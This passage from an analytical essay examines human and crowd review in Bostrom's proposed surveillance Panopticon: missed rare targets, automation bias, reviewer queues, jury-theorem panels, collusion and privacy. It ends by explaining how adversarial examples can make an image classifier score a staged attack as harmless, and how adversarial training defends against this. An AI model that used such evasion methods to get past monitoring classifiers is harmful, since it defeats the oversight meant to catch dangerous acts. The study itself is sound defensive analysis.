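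Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a study described in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Six radiologists later reread the same cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed fewer. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern among 125 new recruits in the United States.

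Targets appeared in 2 to 5 per cent of cases in most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues collected, and the shift was larger where targets were rarer. In the earlier example, only about two flags in a million would be real. The closest evidence comes from *The ultra-rare-item effect*, in which Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They had to look for 78 kinds of item and may have neglected the rarest, so an officer looking for a single kind of threat might do better.

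If officers miss 30 per cent of the real attacks they see, and each attack produces one flag, about 2,500 of the 8,200 attempts a year get past them. Slow weapons are much less of a problem because officers have more than one chance to catch the attacker. In the earlier example, with 15 hours of visible preparation, the software alone would miss about one attacker a year. If officers dismissed 30 per cent of the correct flags, about 15 would escape, and it would take 21 hours of visible preparation to bring the number back to about one. The figures for slow weapons assume that one officer dismissing a flag does not make the next officer more likely to dismiss another.

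### Seeing threats that are not there

People can also err in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which volunteers sorted items one at a time, without feedback, into categories with no sharp boundary. As clear members of a category became rarer, the volunteers widened the category to include doubtful items. When they got feedback after each answer, they became stricter instead.

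An officer deciding whether a kitchen looks like a weapons laboratory is sorting doubtful cases more than searching for an object, and might therefore start to see threats in ordinary kitchens. I expect the feedback in Bostrom's system to prevent this, because officers would soon learn when they had sent an inspector to a false alarm but would normally learn nothing after dismissing a flag. After a few hundred fruitless inspections, most people would probably want stronger evidence before sending an inspector.

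### Attention over a shift

In classic experiments on watchkeeping, people often began to miss more signals after about 15 minutes. Apparently for this reason, European rules limit continuous X-ray screening of cabin baggage to 20 minutes, after which screeners take a break or change tasks.

At real airports the decline seems modest. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, let 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time over four months. The screeners detected a stable share of test images unless the workload was high, when they sped up and missed more. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners handling more than 5.4 images a minute detected 94 per cent of test images at first, 92 per cent after 20 minutes and 87 per cent after 30. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners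 in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 decisions by 1,482 screeners and found a small decline, steeper under heavy load, and much larger differences between individual screeners.

Rotation may therefore improve officers' comfort more than their accuracy. In a simulation by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), screeners performed equally well over an hour with or without breaks, but those who took breaks felt less distress. Officers would also see only one clip every three minutes, a far lighter load than airport screeners have. But these studies cover sessions of up to an hour, and an officer's shift lasts eight hours. If officers spent half of each shift on other work, the stations would need twice as many officers.

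### Trusting the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. The Panopticon makes errors of omission almost unavoidable, since officers see only what the software flags.

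Following wrong advice from an AI can make people's judgments much less accurate. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians image-based explanations of the AI's advice did not significantly reduce this effect. But the clinicians had reason to think the advice was usually good, while an officer who has seen thousands of false flags will soon stop trusting them. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* (2026) describes how frequent, low-value alerts make clinicians respond less.

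Whether officers dismiss or accept too much depends partly on how bad each mistake is. The odds against a flag being a real attack are about 540,000 to 1. Suppose a missed attack is R times as bad as a needless intervention. To minimise expected harm, an officer should act if an attack is at least 540,000/R times as likely as harmless activity to produce such a clip. If R is a million, that ratio is about one half, so the officer should act unless harmless activity is at least about twice as likely to produce the clip. If R is a thousand, the officer should act only if an attack is at least 540 times as likely to produce it.

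A million deaths are surely more than a thousand times as bad as a wasted police visit, so by this calculation officers should act on a great many clips. However, the police could not respond to millions of calls a day, and managers would soon discourage them. Officers reprimanded for each wasted call will behave as if R were small, but after a real attack, fear of blame will make them behave as if it were enormous. Officers are also more likely to accept a flag if the software attaches a confident written explanation and they know too little about the activity to check it.

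### The father's photographs

Google's search for child sexual abuse imagery also combines software with human review. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, known publicly as Mark, photographed an infection in his young son's genital area because a nurse had asked for pictures before an online appointment. His phone copied the photographs to Google's cloud, and the software flagged them. A human moderator would then have reviewed them, according to PetaPixel's *Google Flags Photos of Father’s Sick Son as Child Abuse, Informs Police* (2022). Mark lost his account two days after taking the pictures.

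Mark appealed, and Google refused without further explanation. Its review team had also flagged a video he had made, and the San Francisco police were already investigating him, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. A father in Houston had much the same experience after a paediatrician asked him for photographs. Police in both cities soon cleared the fathers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, says Google still refused to restore Mark's account after he showed it the police finding that he had committed no crime.

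The software had described the pictures more or less correctly. They were innocent because the nurse had requested them, which the pictures did not show. EFF says Google's employees went through Mark's entire collection of family photographs, but the extra material did not help. Google received the correction and kept to its decision, whereas in Baltimore County the correction did not reach the people who could act on it.

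*A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) reports that the *New York Times* found at least two cases of wrongly accused parents. Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material and disabled over 270,000 accounts in 2021, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). We can infer little about the error rate from the two cases, because wrongly accused parents have good reasons to keep quiet.

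Bostrom's officer has one advantage over Google's reviewers because the officer can ask for an explanation over the audio link. Mark could have explained the nurse's request in a sentence, and a doctor could have confirmed it. An attacker would have an explanation ready too, so the officer would need some way to check what people say.

### What the work does to reviewers

Content moderators, who judge flagged posts for social media companies, do the most similar existing job. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* that moderators look at beheadings, cruelty to animals and child abuse, and report anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Many have to screen thousands of graphic images or videos a day, according to *When Testing AI Tests Us*.

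An officer would see about 160 clips a shift, most showing people doing harmless things, so they would probably be exposed to less horror. But the footage would be live and would include bedrooms and hospitals. An officer who saw a beating would know it was happening at that moment, and might have orders to look only for weapons of mass destruction. Lewitzka and colleagues examine altering images to protect the people who view them, but here that could hide an important detail, such as the label on a small bottle.

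Distress and boredom both give people reasons to leave. If a quarter of the 120,000 employees in the earlier example left each year, the stations would have to train 30,000 replacements. Many of the officers on duty at any time would be new, and the ones who left might include the best.

### Waiting for a reviewer

The earlier estimate of 74,000 officers a day assumed that every officer is busy every minute of the shift. In practice that would be disastrous, because alarms do not arrive at even intervals. If alarms come at random and review times vary randomly around an average of *t*, a clip sent to a single officer waits on average

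wait = t × u / (1 − u)

where *u* is the share of the time the officer is busy. As *u* approaches 1, the wait grows without limit. Sharing a queue among several officers helps a great deal, since a clip then goes to whoever is free first. The table uses an average review time of three minutes.

| Share of time officers are busy | Average wait, one officer | Average wait, ten officers sharing a queue |
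|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 90% | 27 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 5 hours | 29 minutes |

With thousands of officers in one pool, waits would be negligible even at 95 per cent, but the stations could not pool everyone, because officers need to understand the language on the recording and few people can tell one kind of bacterial culture from another. The specialists would have the longest queues, and their clips are the most likely to matter for an engineered pathogen. That delay may be harmless if the pathogen takes a year to make.

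Surges are harder to absorb. Suppose a pool has 1,000 officers on duty who are normally busy 95 per cent of the time, and alarms rise by 20 per cent for an hour. By the end of the hour, about 2,800 clips are waiting and a new one waits over eight minutes. Once alarms return to normal, the pool needs nearly three hours to clear the backlog. If a faulty software update doubled the number of alarms for a whole eight-hour shift, a clip arriving at the end of the shift would wait more than seven hours. Bostrom's kitchen-sink bomb would be finished by then, and for easy nukes even the eight-minute wait would be too long.

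Backlogs probably reduce accuracy as well. Latscha and colleagues cite field evidence that screeners hurry when passenger queues are long, and in the trial by Buser and colleagues, hurrying reduced detections. Running the stations at 80 per cent of capacity instead of 100 would take about 92,000 officers a day. That modest increase in staffing would avoid most of the delay, though a large surge would still overwhelm the stations.

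### Test clips and other remedies

Many airports project images of guns and bombs onto X-rays of real bags, then tell the screener whether he or she caught them. In the trial by Buser and colleagues, about 2 per cent of the images were tests of this kind. At the same rate, an officer in the Panopticon would see three or four test clips a shift, but only one real case every 15 years. The stations would need about 1,600 more officers to review the test clips.

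Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such tests in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students searched for the letters T and O among similar shapes, and in some blocks the researchers added test trials with a known target and feedback. In one experiment, the test trials raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent. In another, all the test trials contained the same letter, and the students became no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking suggested that the test trials had drawn their attention towards shapes like the test targets.

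This is a serious limitation for the Panopticon. Officers who practised on staged attacks would probably get better at recognising similar attacks, but might get no better at recognising a method that nobody had staged. The classifier has the same weakness, so officers trained on test clips could miss the same attacks as the software.

Test clips would at least show which officers perform badly. Since individuals differ so much, choosing and retraining officers may help more than rotating them. But a good score on familiar tests can be misleading. In some airport data, screeners caught over 90 per cent of projected images, whereas *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners.

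Several other remedies have done little in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues list delaying the answer, showing people which parts of the picture they had not looked at, and recording them on video. Recording improved detection in general but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect. Bostrom's officers would also be under observation. Asking people to pick the item that looked most like the target eliminated the effect, but they had to pick something from every harmless picture. The effect returned when researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target.

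Short bursts of frequent targets with feedback do work, though *Individual differences* notes that they also increase false alarms. If the false alarm rate rose by one percentage point, there would be 118,000 more needless interventions a day. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that people also become more willing to report a target when they are falsely told that they have missed some. Stations could hardly use false feedback for years without the officers noticing.

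More context should help an officer judge intent, but gathering it takes time. An officer who watched earlier footage and questioned the wearer might need six minutes instead of three, which would double the number of staff needed. A second AI model could summarise the earlier footage, but this could increase automation bias. A plain warning about AI error may reduce that risk. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that people who received such a warning took on less of an AI's bias.

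*From model failure to system harm* mentions another approach, withholding some of the AI's recommendations so that people have to judge for themselves. In the Panopticon, officers receive only flagged clips, so they always know the software's assessment before they watch. The operators could hide it by mixing in random unflagged footage. This would also give them some check on what the software misses, but officers would also be watching people the software had not flagged, which the two-stage design was meant to prevent.

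## How many reviewers should see each clip

In Bostrom's vignette a single officer judges each flagged clip, and single judges miss many rare targets. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a system that would anonymise the clip and send it to 100 random citizens, who would have a duty to watch it and vote on whether it warrants further investigation. If at least 10 per cent voted yes, the authorities would receive the clip with the identifying details restored. Bostrom presents this as possible in theory and gives no reason for either number. One attraction is that officials would not learn who was in a clip until at least ten strangers had voted to have it investigated.

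### What the two numbers do

Suppose each of *n* reviewers votes separately and has the same chance *p* of voting yes on a given clip. The chance of exactly *k* yes votes is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. Adding up the results for every *k* from 10 to 100 gives the chance that Bostrom's panel forwards the clip. The table compares it with two smaller panels that also require yes votes from a tenth of their members.

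| Chance that one reviewer votes yes | 10 reviewers, 1 vote needed | 20 reviewers, 2 votes needed | 100 reviewers, 10 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 6% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 40% | 26% | 3% |
| 10% | 65% | 61% | 55% |
| 20% | 89% | 93% | 99.8% |

A panel will usually forward a clip only if the share of people who find it suspicious exceeds the share of votes required. If Bostrom required 20 votes instead of ten, his panel would forward only about one in 500 of the clips that 10 per cent of people find suspicious, and about half of those that 20 per cent find suspicious.

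A larger panel separates clips on either side of that line more reliably. With *n* reviewers, the share of yes votes typically differs from *p* by about the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. When *p* is 10 per cent, this is 9.5 percentage points for ten reviewers, 3 points for 100 and 1 point for 1,000. More reviewers therefore give a better estimate of how many people would find the clip suspicious, though those people may still be wrong.

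Panels are very good at correcting individual lapses. In the earlier example, officers missed 30 per cent of the real attacks they saw. If 70 per cent of citizens would recognise an attack, and their lapses were unrelated, a panel of 100 would practically never cast fewer than ten yes votes.

### Sharing out 11.8 million alarms

With 11.8 million false alarms a day, a small change in how suspicious people are greatly changes how many harmless clips the panels forward. They forward about 400 a day if each citizen has a 2 per cent chance of voting yes on a harmless clip, and about 333,000 if the chance is 5 per cent. Suppose 20 per cent of people vote yes on each of the 22 real cases, so that nearly all of them reach the authorities. About one forwarded case in 20 is then real at the 2 per cent rate, compared with one in 15,000 at the 5 per cent rate. Only the first is better than Bostrom's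 hundred innocent people per plotter.

The panels would watch 1.18 billion clips a day. If roughly 5.8 billion adults shared the work, each would spend only three minutes on one clip about every five days, but the total would equal the full-time work of 7.4 million people. In return, the authorities would need only about 2,100 officers to review the 333,000 cases forwarded each day, instead of 74,000 to review everything.

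Citizens would have even less practice than officers. The average adult would see a real attack about once in 7,000 years, so their tendency to miss rare targets could be very strong. They would also have little reason to try hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that members of large anonymous bodies may feel less responsible and put less effort into judging. On a harmless clip with a 2 per cent yes rate, one person's vote would change the result about once in 7,000 times, or about once a century for someone who reviews a clip every five days.

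A calculating citizen might also vote against their own judgment. The encyclopedia describes a juror who believes the defendant is guilty but reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight jurors are evenly split. In that case four of them must believe in innocence, so she votes for innocence too. In Bostrom's panel, a vote matters only if exactly nine of the other 99 people say yes. If 2 per cent of people say yes to a harmless clip and 20 per cent say yes to an attack, that result is about 12 times as likely for an attack as for a harmless clip, so the same reasoning would push this citizen towards yes. Most people probably would not reason this way about a three-minute clip, and many would want to answer honestly.

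### Stopping the vote early

The system could show the clip to one panel member at a time and stop once the remaining votes could no longer change the result. This saves few votes on a harmless clip, because 91 people have to vote no before ten yes votes become impossible. With a 2 per cent yes rate, reaching 91 no votes takes about 93 votes on average.

Voting in two stages saves more. If 20 people watch first, and the other 80 watch only if at least one of the 20 votes yes, the average harmless clip needs 47 votes. The first stage would discard about 1 per cent of the clips that 20 per cent of people find suspicious. Requiring two yes votes would reduce the average to 25 but discard 7 per cent of those clips.

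A better method, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, updates a score after every vote. Suppose the system must distinguish clips with a 2 per cent yes rate from clips with a 20 per cent yes rate. Each clip starts with a score of 1. Each yes multiplies the score by 0.20/0.02, or 10, and each no multiplies it by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. The system drops the clip when the score falls below 0.0023 and forwards it when the score rises above 29,000. Thirty no votes in a row are enough to drop a clip, and five yes votes in a row are enough to forward it.

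This would be about as accurate as Bostrom's panel on these two kinds of clip and would need about 40 votes for a harmless one. The public's total work would fall from 7.4 million full-time jobs to about 3 million. But 40 people watching one after another for three minutes each would take two hours. Showing the clip to ten people at a time would cut this to about a quarter of an hour but waste some votes. That delay is acceptable for a pathogen that takes a year to make but too long for easy nukes, for which the system would have to find 100 people free to watch at once.

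### When larger groups are more often right

The best-known argument for trusting panels is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and each member has the same probability, above one half, of being right, independently of the others. Then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, which avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If each member is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

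The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. As the number of votes grows, the share that are correct settles near 60 per cent, which is above the half needed for a majority. The same argument works for Bostrom's rule, but with a dividing line of 10 per cent instead of half. A large enough panel will almost always decide correctly if more than 10 per cent of people find each real attack suspicious and fewer than 10 per cent find each harmless clip suspicious.

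Overall accuracy is a poor measure of reviewers when attacks are rare. Someone who votes "harmless" on every clip will be right about 999,998 times in a million. A panel of such people would meet Condorcet's condition on accuracy, and its majority would almost always be right, but it would never catch an attacker. Reviewers should instead be judged on how they vote when a clip does show an attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people may be right less than half the time when the truth is something very specific and unlikely, as an attack would be. Bostrom's low threshold is a sensible response, because only a tenth of the panel has to recognise the attack.

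### Votes that go wrong together

Condorcet's other condition, independence, is much harder to meet. Secret voting stops people from copying each other, but their votes would still not be independent, because all 100 citizens would watch the same clip from the same camera. If poor light hides the label on a bottle, none of them can read it. A hundred reviewers looking at the father's photographs would have been no more able than one to know that a nurse had requested them.

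Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows evidence to mislead everyone sometimes, as long as it helps people more often than it misleads them. Accuracy then rises with group size towards a ceiling equal to the probability that the evidence points the right way plus half the probability that it points neither way. So if a fifth of attacks look entirely innocent on camera, a larger panel will not find them, nor can it find attacks that the software never flagged.

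The usual way to measure the loss from dependence is the correlation *r* between two reviewers' votes. It is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if they always agree. Correlation multiplies the variance of the number of yes votes by the *design effect*,

1 + (n − 1) × r

and dividing *n* by this number gives the effective number of independent reviewers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies this formula to teams of AI agents. With *r* at 0.1, the design effect for 100 reviewers is 10.9, so they count as about nine. Twenty reviewers count as about seven, and even a million would count as fewer than ten. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) makes the general point that there is little use in adding voters whose votes are highly correlated.

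Here, correlation means that some harmless clips look suspicious to many people. Suppose 99 per cent of the false alarms have a yes rate of 2 per cent, and the other 1 per cent, perhaps clips of people in masks weighing powders, have a rate of 20 per cent. The panels would forward nearly all of the second group, about 118,000 clips a day, instead of about 400. In this example *r* is only about 0.015.

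The next table shows how a correlation of 0.1 affects Bostrom's panel. It assumes that yes rates vary smoothly from clip to clip (following a beta distribution) and that each attack produces one flag.

| | Independent votes | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless clips forwarded (2% yes rate on average) | 0.003%, or 400 a day | 6%, or 740,000 a day |
| Real attacks dropped (20% yes rate on average) | 0.2%, or 19 a year | 24%, or about 2,000 a year |

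The value of 0.1 is an assumption, but the volunteer trial suggested earlier could measure the real value. If it were close to 0.1, a hundred-person panel would be far less precise than it appears, and the operators could save a great deal of work by using 20 people.

Some correlation between votes comes from shared advice. In a standard model, an opinion leader votes first and each other voter copies the leader with some probability. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates that model into correlations. In its simplest form, where the leader and the voters have the same yes rate, the correlation between two voters is the square of the copying probability. Voters who copy the leader only about a third of the time therefore have a correlation of 0.1. If the software attached a written explanation to each clip, the explanation could easily have that much influence, so the operators should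 probably withhold explanations until the reviewers have voted.

Replacing the citizens with AI models would protect privacy, but the models' errors may be correlated too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of panels whose members are equally accurate. Its figures are consistent with a panel of 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between their underlying scores (about 0.12 between their votes), they were all wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5 about once in 66. A unanimous "harmless" from such a panel would look completely certain even when it was wrong.

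Operators could give reviewers different evidence so that their errors are less correlated. Some might watch another camera angle, and others might watch the previous hour sped up. This would probably help more than adding reviewers who all watch the same three minutes, but it would also show strangers more of the person's life.

### Crowds and experts

There is some evidence that ordinary people can judge video well. Pew Research Center's *Crowdsourcing a video coding project* reports that crowdsourcing the classification of videos can be as effective as employing trained research assistants. *Glance* describes a tool that lets researchers ask questions in ordinary language about a large collection of video. Many paid online workers examine the footage in parallel, and the tool combines their answers. *Glance Privacy*, by Gordon, Lasecki and colleagues, reports that such methods have cut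 the time needed from days to seconds.

These results make it plausible that citizens could quickly recognise Bostrom's glass, metal and battery if they were told what to look for. They are much weaker evidence that citizens could judge intentions, because behavioural researchers mostly ask about things a viewer can see or hear, and a trained assistant can check the answers. Research assistants are also not experts in making pathogens.

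Suppose only 5 per cent of adults know enough to recognise an attack in a laboratory clip, and everyone else votes no. The panel would drop the clip 97 per cent of the time. A panel of 1,000 with the same 10 per cent rule would almost certainly drop it, because the share of yes votes in a larger panel would usually be closer to 5 per cent. For advanced biology, the true share of adults who know enough is probably far below 5 per cent. If one adult in 1,000 had the relevant training, nine in ten of the smaller panels would include nobody with it.

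A panel with the same average knowledge could do much better if the operators chose its members for each clip. Ten microbiologists who always recognised the danger would be enough to forward the clip, even if the other 90 members never did. *More, better or different?* (2024) discusses a similar result by the mathematician Wassily Hoeffding, which identifies the jury most likely to reach a correct majority for a given average competence. The paper also reviews work that balances jurors' salaries against the cost of wrong decisions. For the Panopticon, that balance would favour a few paid specialists for laboratory footage, though they would have the longest queues.

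The panel could also discuss the clip before voting. One microbiologist might then persuade the others, whereas under Bostrom's rule that person has only one vote in 100. Discussion usually improves people's judgments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but it can also spread a mistake through the whole group. Court juries also deliberate, so their record would be a better guide to this version than to a panel of strangers who vote separately.

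### A rule that requires two people

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act already requires at least two people to check each match from remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match until these people, who must have the necessary competence, training and authority, have separately verified and confirmed it. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also requires the system's logs to identify them. The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it could be absent in the cases closest to Bostrom's.

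The rule is not yet in force. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed several of the Act's main obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for this group of systems. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

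Requiring both reviewers to agree protects more innocent people but misses more correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 0.25 per cent of them. But if each recognises 70 per cent of correct matches, both will recognise only 49 per cent. If one vote were enough, the pair would confirm 91 per cent of correct matches and nearly 10 per cent of false ones.

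The European two-person rule makes sense for facial recognition, where officers can compare two pictures and the police may get another chance to find the person. Bostrom's rule errs toward investigating, which suits a system where missing an attack would be far worse than investigating someone needlessly. The two-person rule would leave about 30,000 false cases a day if it were applied to the Panopticon's alarms, and it would discard half of the real ones.

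### Prejudice and collusion

A 10 per cent threshold lets a small minority send someone's footage to the authorities. Suppose 15 per cent of adults find it suspicious when people of a certain religion gather in a private house. Bostrom's panel would forward about 94 per cent of such clips. Adding reviewers would make this worse, since a panel of 1,000 would forward practically all of them. Anonymising the clip would not help much, because clothing, language and prayers could still reveal the group.

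Organised voters could have the same effect on purpose. If 5 per cent of adults agreed to vote yes on every clip that showed a member of some group, and everyone else voted yes 2 per cent of the time, the panels would forward 15 per cent of those clips instead of 0.003 per cent. The conspirators would not need to know who was in the clip or who else was on the panel. With the ten-person panel, a single hostile vote would be enough to forward a clip.

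Accomplices would find it much harder to hide an attack. They would need to keep the yes votes below ten, and random selection would almost never give them enough seats if most other people recognised the danger. They could still try to overwhelm the authorities by voting yes on everything. If 5 per cent of adults did this, the panels would forward about 1.8 million false cases a day, which would take more than 11,000 officers to review.

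Raising the threshold to 30 per cent would largely defeat both groups, but it would also miss the attacks that only a fifth of people recognise. Operators could instead look for voters who vote yes unusually often on clips of one group of people, and stop selecting them. This would catch a crude campaign more easily than a common prejudice, and it would require a record of how every citizen votes.

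### What strangers would see

At one false alarm per million windows, the average person triggers an alarm every two years. If Bostrom's panel of a hundred reviewed each clip instead of a single officer, about 50 strangers a year would see some part of the average person's life, rather than one every two years.

Hiding faces would only partly protect people. Lasecki, Gordon and colleagues (2015) warn in *Preserving Privacy in Crowd-Powered Systems* that images sent to online workers may accidentally show faces or location clues in the background. They add that software has trouble finding sensitive details because recognising them often takes a lot of context. The Panopticon would also need to keep much of that context for the panel to judge the clip.

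Suppose 1,000 people would recognise a given person from their voice, home or habits. These might include a former partner or an employer. If the system chose panels from all the world's adults, someone on the panel would recognise the person in about one clip in 58,000, or about 200 clips a day. But panel members have to understand what people in the clip are saying. If each panel came from a language community with 10 million adults, someone would recognise the person in about 1 per cent of clips, or 118,000 a day.

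Clips of real attacks carry a different risk, because they could teach a dangerous reviewer how to carry one out. About 820,000 people a year would each watch one of these clips. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the system would show an attack method to roughly one such person every year. This would hardly matter if the method were already common knowledge, but it could matter a great deal in the first weeks after a discovery, when few people know it. Using officers as reviewers would reduce the risk, since they would watch real attacks only about 8,200 times a year in total and the authorities could vet them.

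Viewers with no wish to harm anyone could spread the method too. In his story about easy nukes, Bostrom imagines a government banning nuclear physics without giving the reason. Physicists who are barred from their field figure out the secret, and some share it to impress colleagues. Someone who opposes the ban might publish the secret. Members of a review panel would have similar motives, and many could film the screen with their phones.

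Feedback on a real case would confirm to a hundred strangers that the method they had watched was worth stopping. The operators could limit the danger by never telling citizens which clips were real, but people who get no feedback on their votes may gradually start to see threats in harmless footage.

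## How image classifiers can be deceived, and what review can do about it

The misses described so far were accidents, but an attacker could also cause one on purpose by changing something in front of the camera so that the classifier scores the scene as harmless. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often in ways a person would not notice, to make a model misjudge it. Researchers have studied adversarial examples for more than a decade, mostly in still images, and have not found a complete defence.

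### Many small changes in the same direction

The best-known explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts with the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. For an image, the input numbers are the brightness values of its pixels. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most *e*. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker reduces every value that has a positive weight and increases every value that has a negative one. All the small effects then point the same way, and the total is

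largest shift in the score = *e* × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the absolute weights average 0.01 and each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the score shifts by 5.9. On the usual scale, where the score is the logarithm of the odds, 95 per cent confidence that the image shows an attack corresponds to a score of 2.94. Subtracting 5.9 gives −2.96, or about 5 per cent confidence, although the two pictures look identical to a person.

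The attack works because the attacker chooses the direction of every change. Random changes of the same size have almost no effect, because they mostly cancel out. In this example they would typically move the score by about 0.015, so a grainy picture from a cheap camera need not confuse the classifier much.

Goodfellow's team used the same idea to alter images of handwritten digits. An ordinary neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent of them, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. In the Panopticon, a classifier deceived this confidently may score an attack far below any practical threshold for human review. If it were merely unsure, the operators could catch many of the missed attacks by lowering the threshold a little.

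The linear account is exact for linear classifiers, but it is less clear that it explains the failures of neural networks, which are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements in which real networks were markedly less linear in the direction of Goodfellow's alterations than in random directions. This contradicts his explanation, which requires the networks to be close to linear in the direction of the alterations. His recipe for altering images works, but researchers still disagree about why.

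### Training against the worst case

The main defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers train a network on altered images as well as, or instead of, ordinary ones. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the aim as

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, x for a training image, y for its correct label and δ for an alteration that changes no value by more than *e*. The loss, L, measures how wrong the network's answer is. The inner part finds the most harmful alteration of each image. The outer part adjusts the network to reduce its average loss on these altered images.

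Nobody can find the worst alteration exactly, so the training program approximates it. It calculates which small change to each value would increase the loss, makes that change, and repeats this about ten times without exceeding the limit. With these steps, training takes roughly nine times as much computation.

In the experiment with digits, an early, simpler version of this method cut the error rate on altered images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on images with random noise of the same size barely helped. The results are worse for photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected scores for 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of attacks. A model's *robust accuracy* is the share of images it still classifies correctly under these attacks. The table shows the most robust model on each of three tests, in which models sort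 photographs into 10, 100 or 1,000 categories.

| Test | Largest change allowed | Best undefended model, ordinary images | Most robust model, ordinary images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

An attacker who knew everything about the best ImageNet model on the leaderboard could make it misclassify nearly four images in ten. The newest model listed dates from 2024, so a better one may exist elsewhere.

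The defence also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Some of the difference in the table arises because the best undefended models have better designs, but Bunzel still finds an average loss of 4 to 14 percentage points when he compares networks of the same design. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model misclassifies 6.4 per cent of ordinary images, about 13 times the 0.5 per cent error rate of the best undefended model. Classification errors are different from false alarms, but if the Panopticon's false alarms rose by the same factor, the stations would need about 950,000 reviewers on duty instead of 74,000.

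People classify altered images better than networks do, though not perfectly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with a robust accuracy of 73.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, and three members of the research team then tried to classify the 2,629 altered images it had misclassified. Their average accuracy across all the altered images would be about 90 per cent, assuming people would also have recognised every image the network got right. This is an upper estimate from a very small group, and the alterations were designed to deceive the network, not people.

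The team judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed what they were labelled as. Without them, the network scores 79.5 per cent and people about 96.5, so the gap stays at 17 percentage points.

More computing power would close the gap slowly. The team extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 per cent, and that reaching human performance would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Better training methods could prove that forecast far too pessimistic, but the best score on the leaderboard is still only 1.6 points higher than the team's.

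### Robust does not mean human-like

Adversarial training protects only against the alterations that the formula allows. An attacker has no reason to stay within a limit of 8/255, and may change one object completely while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged.

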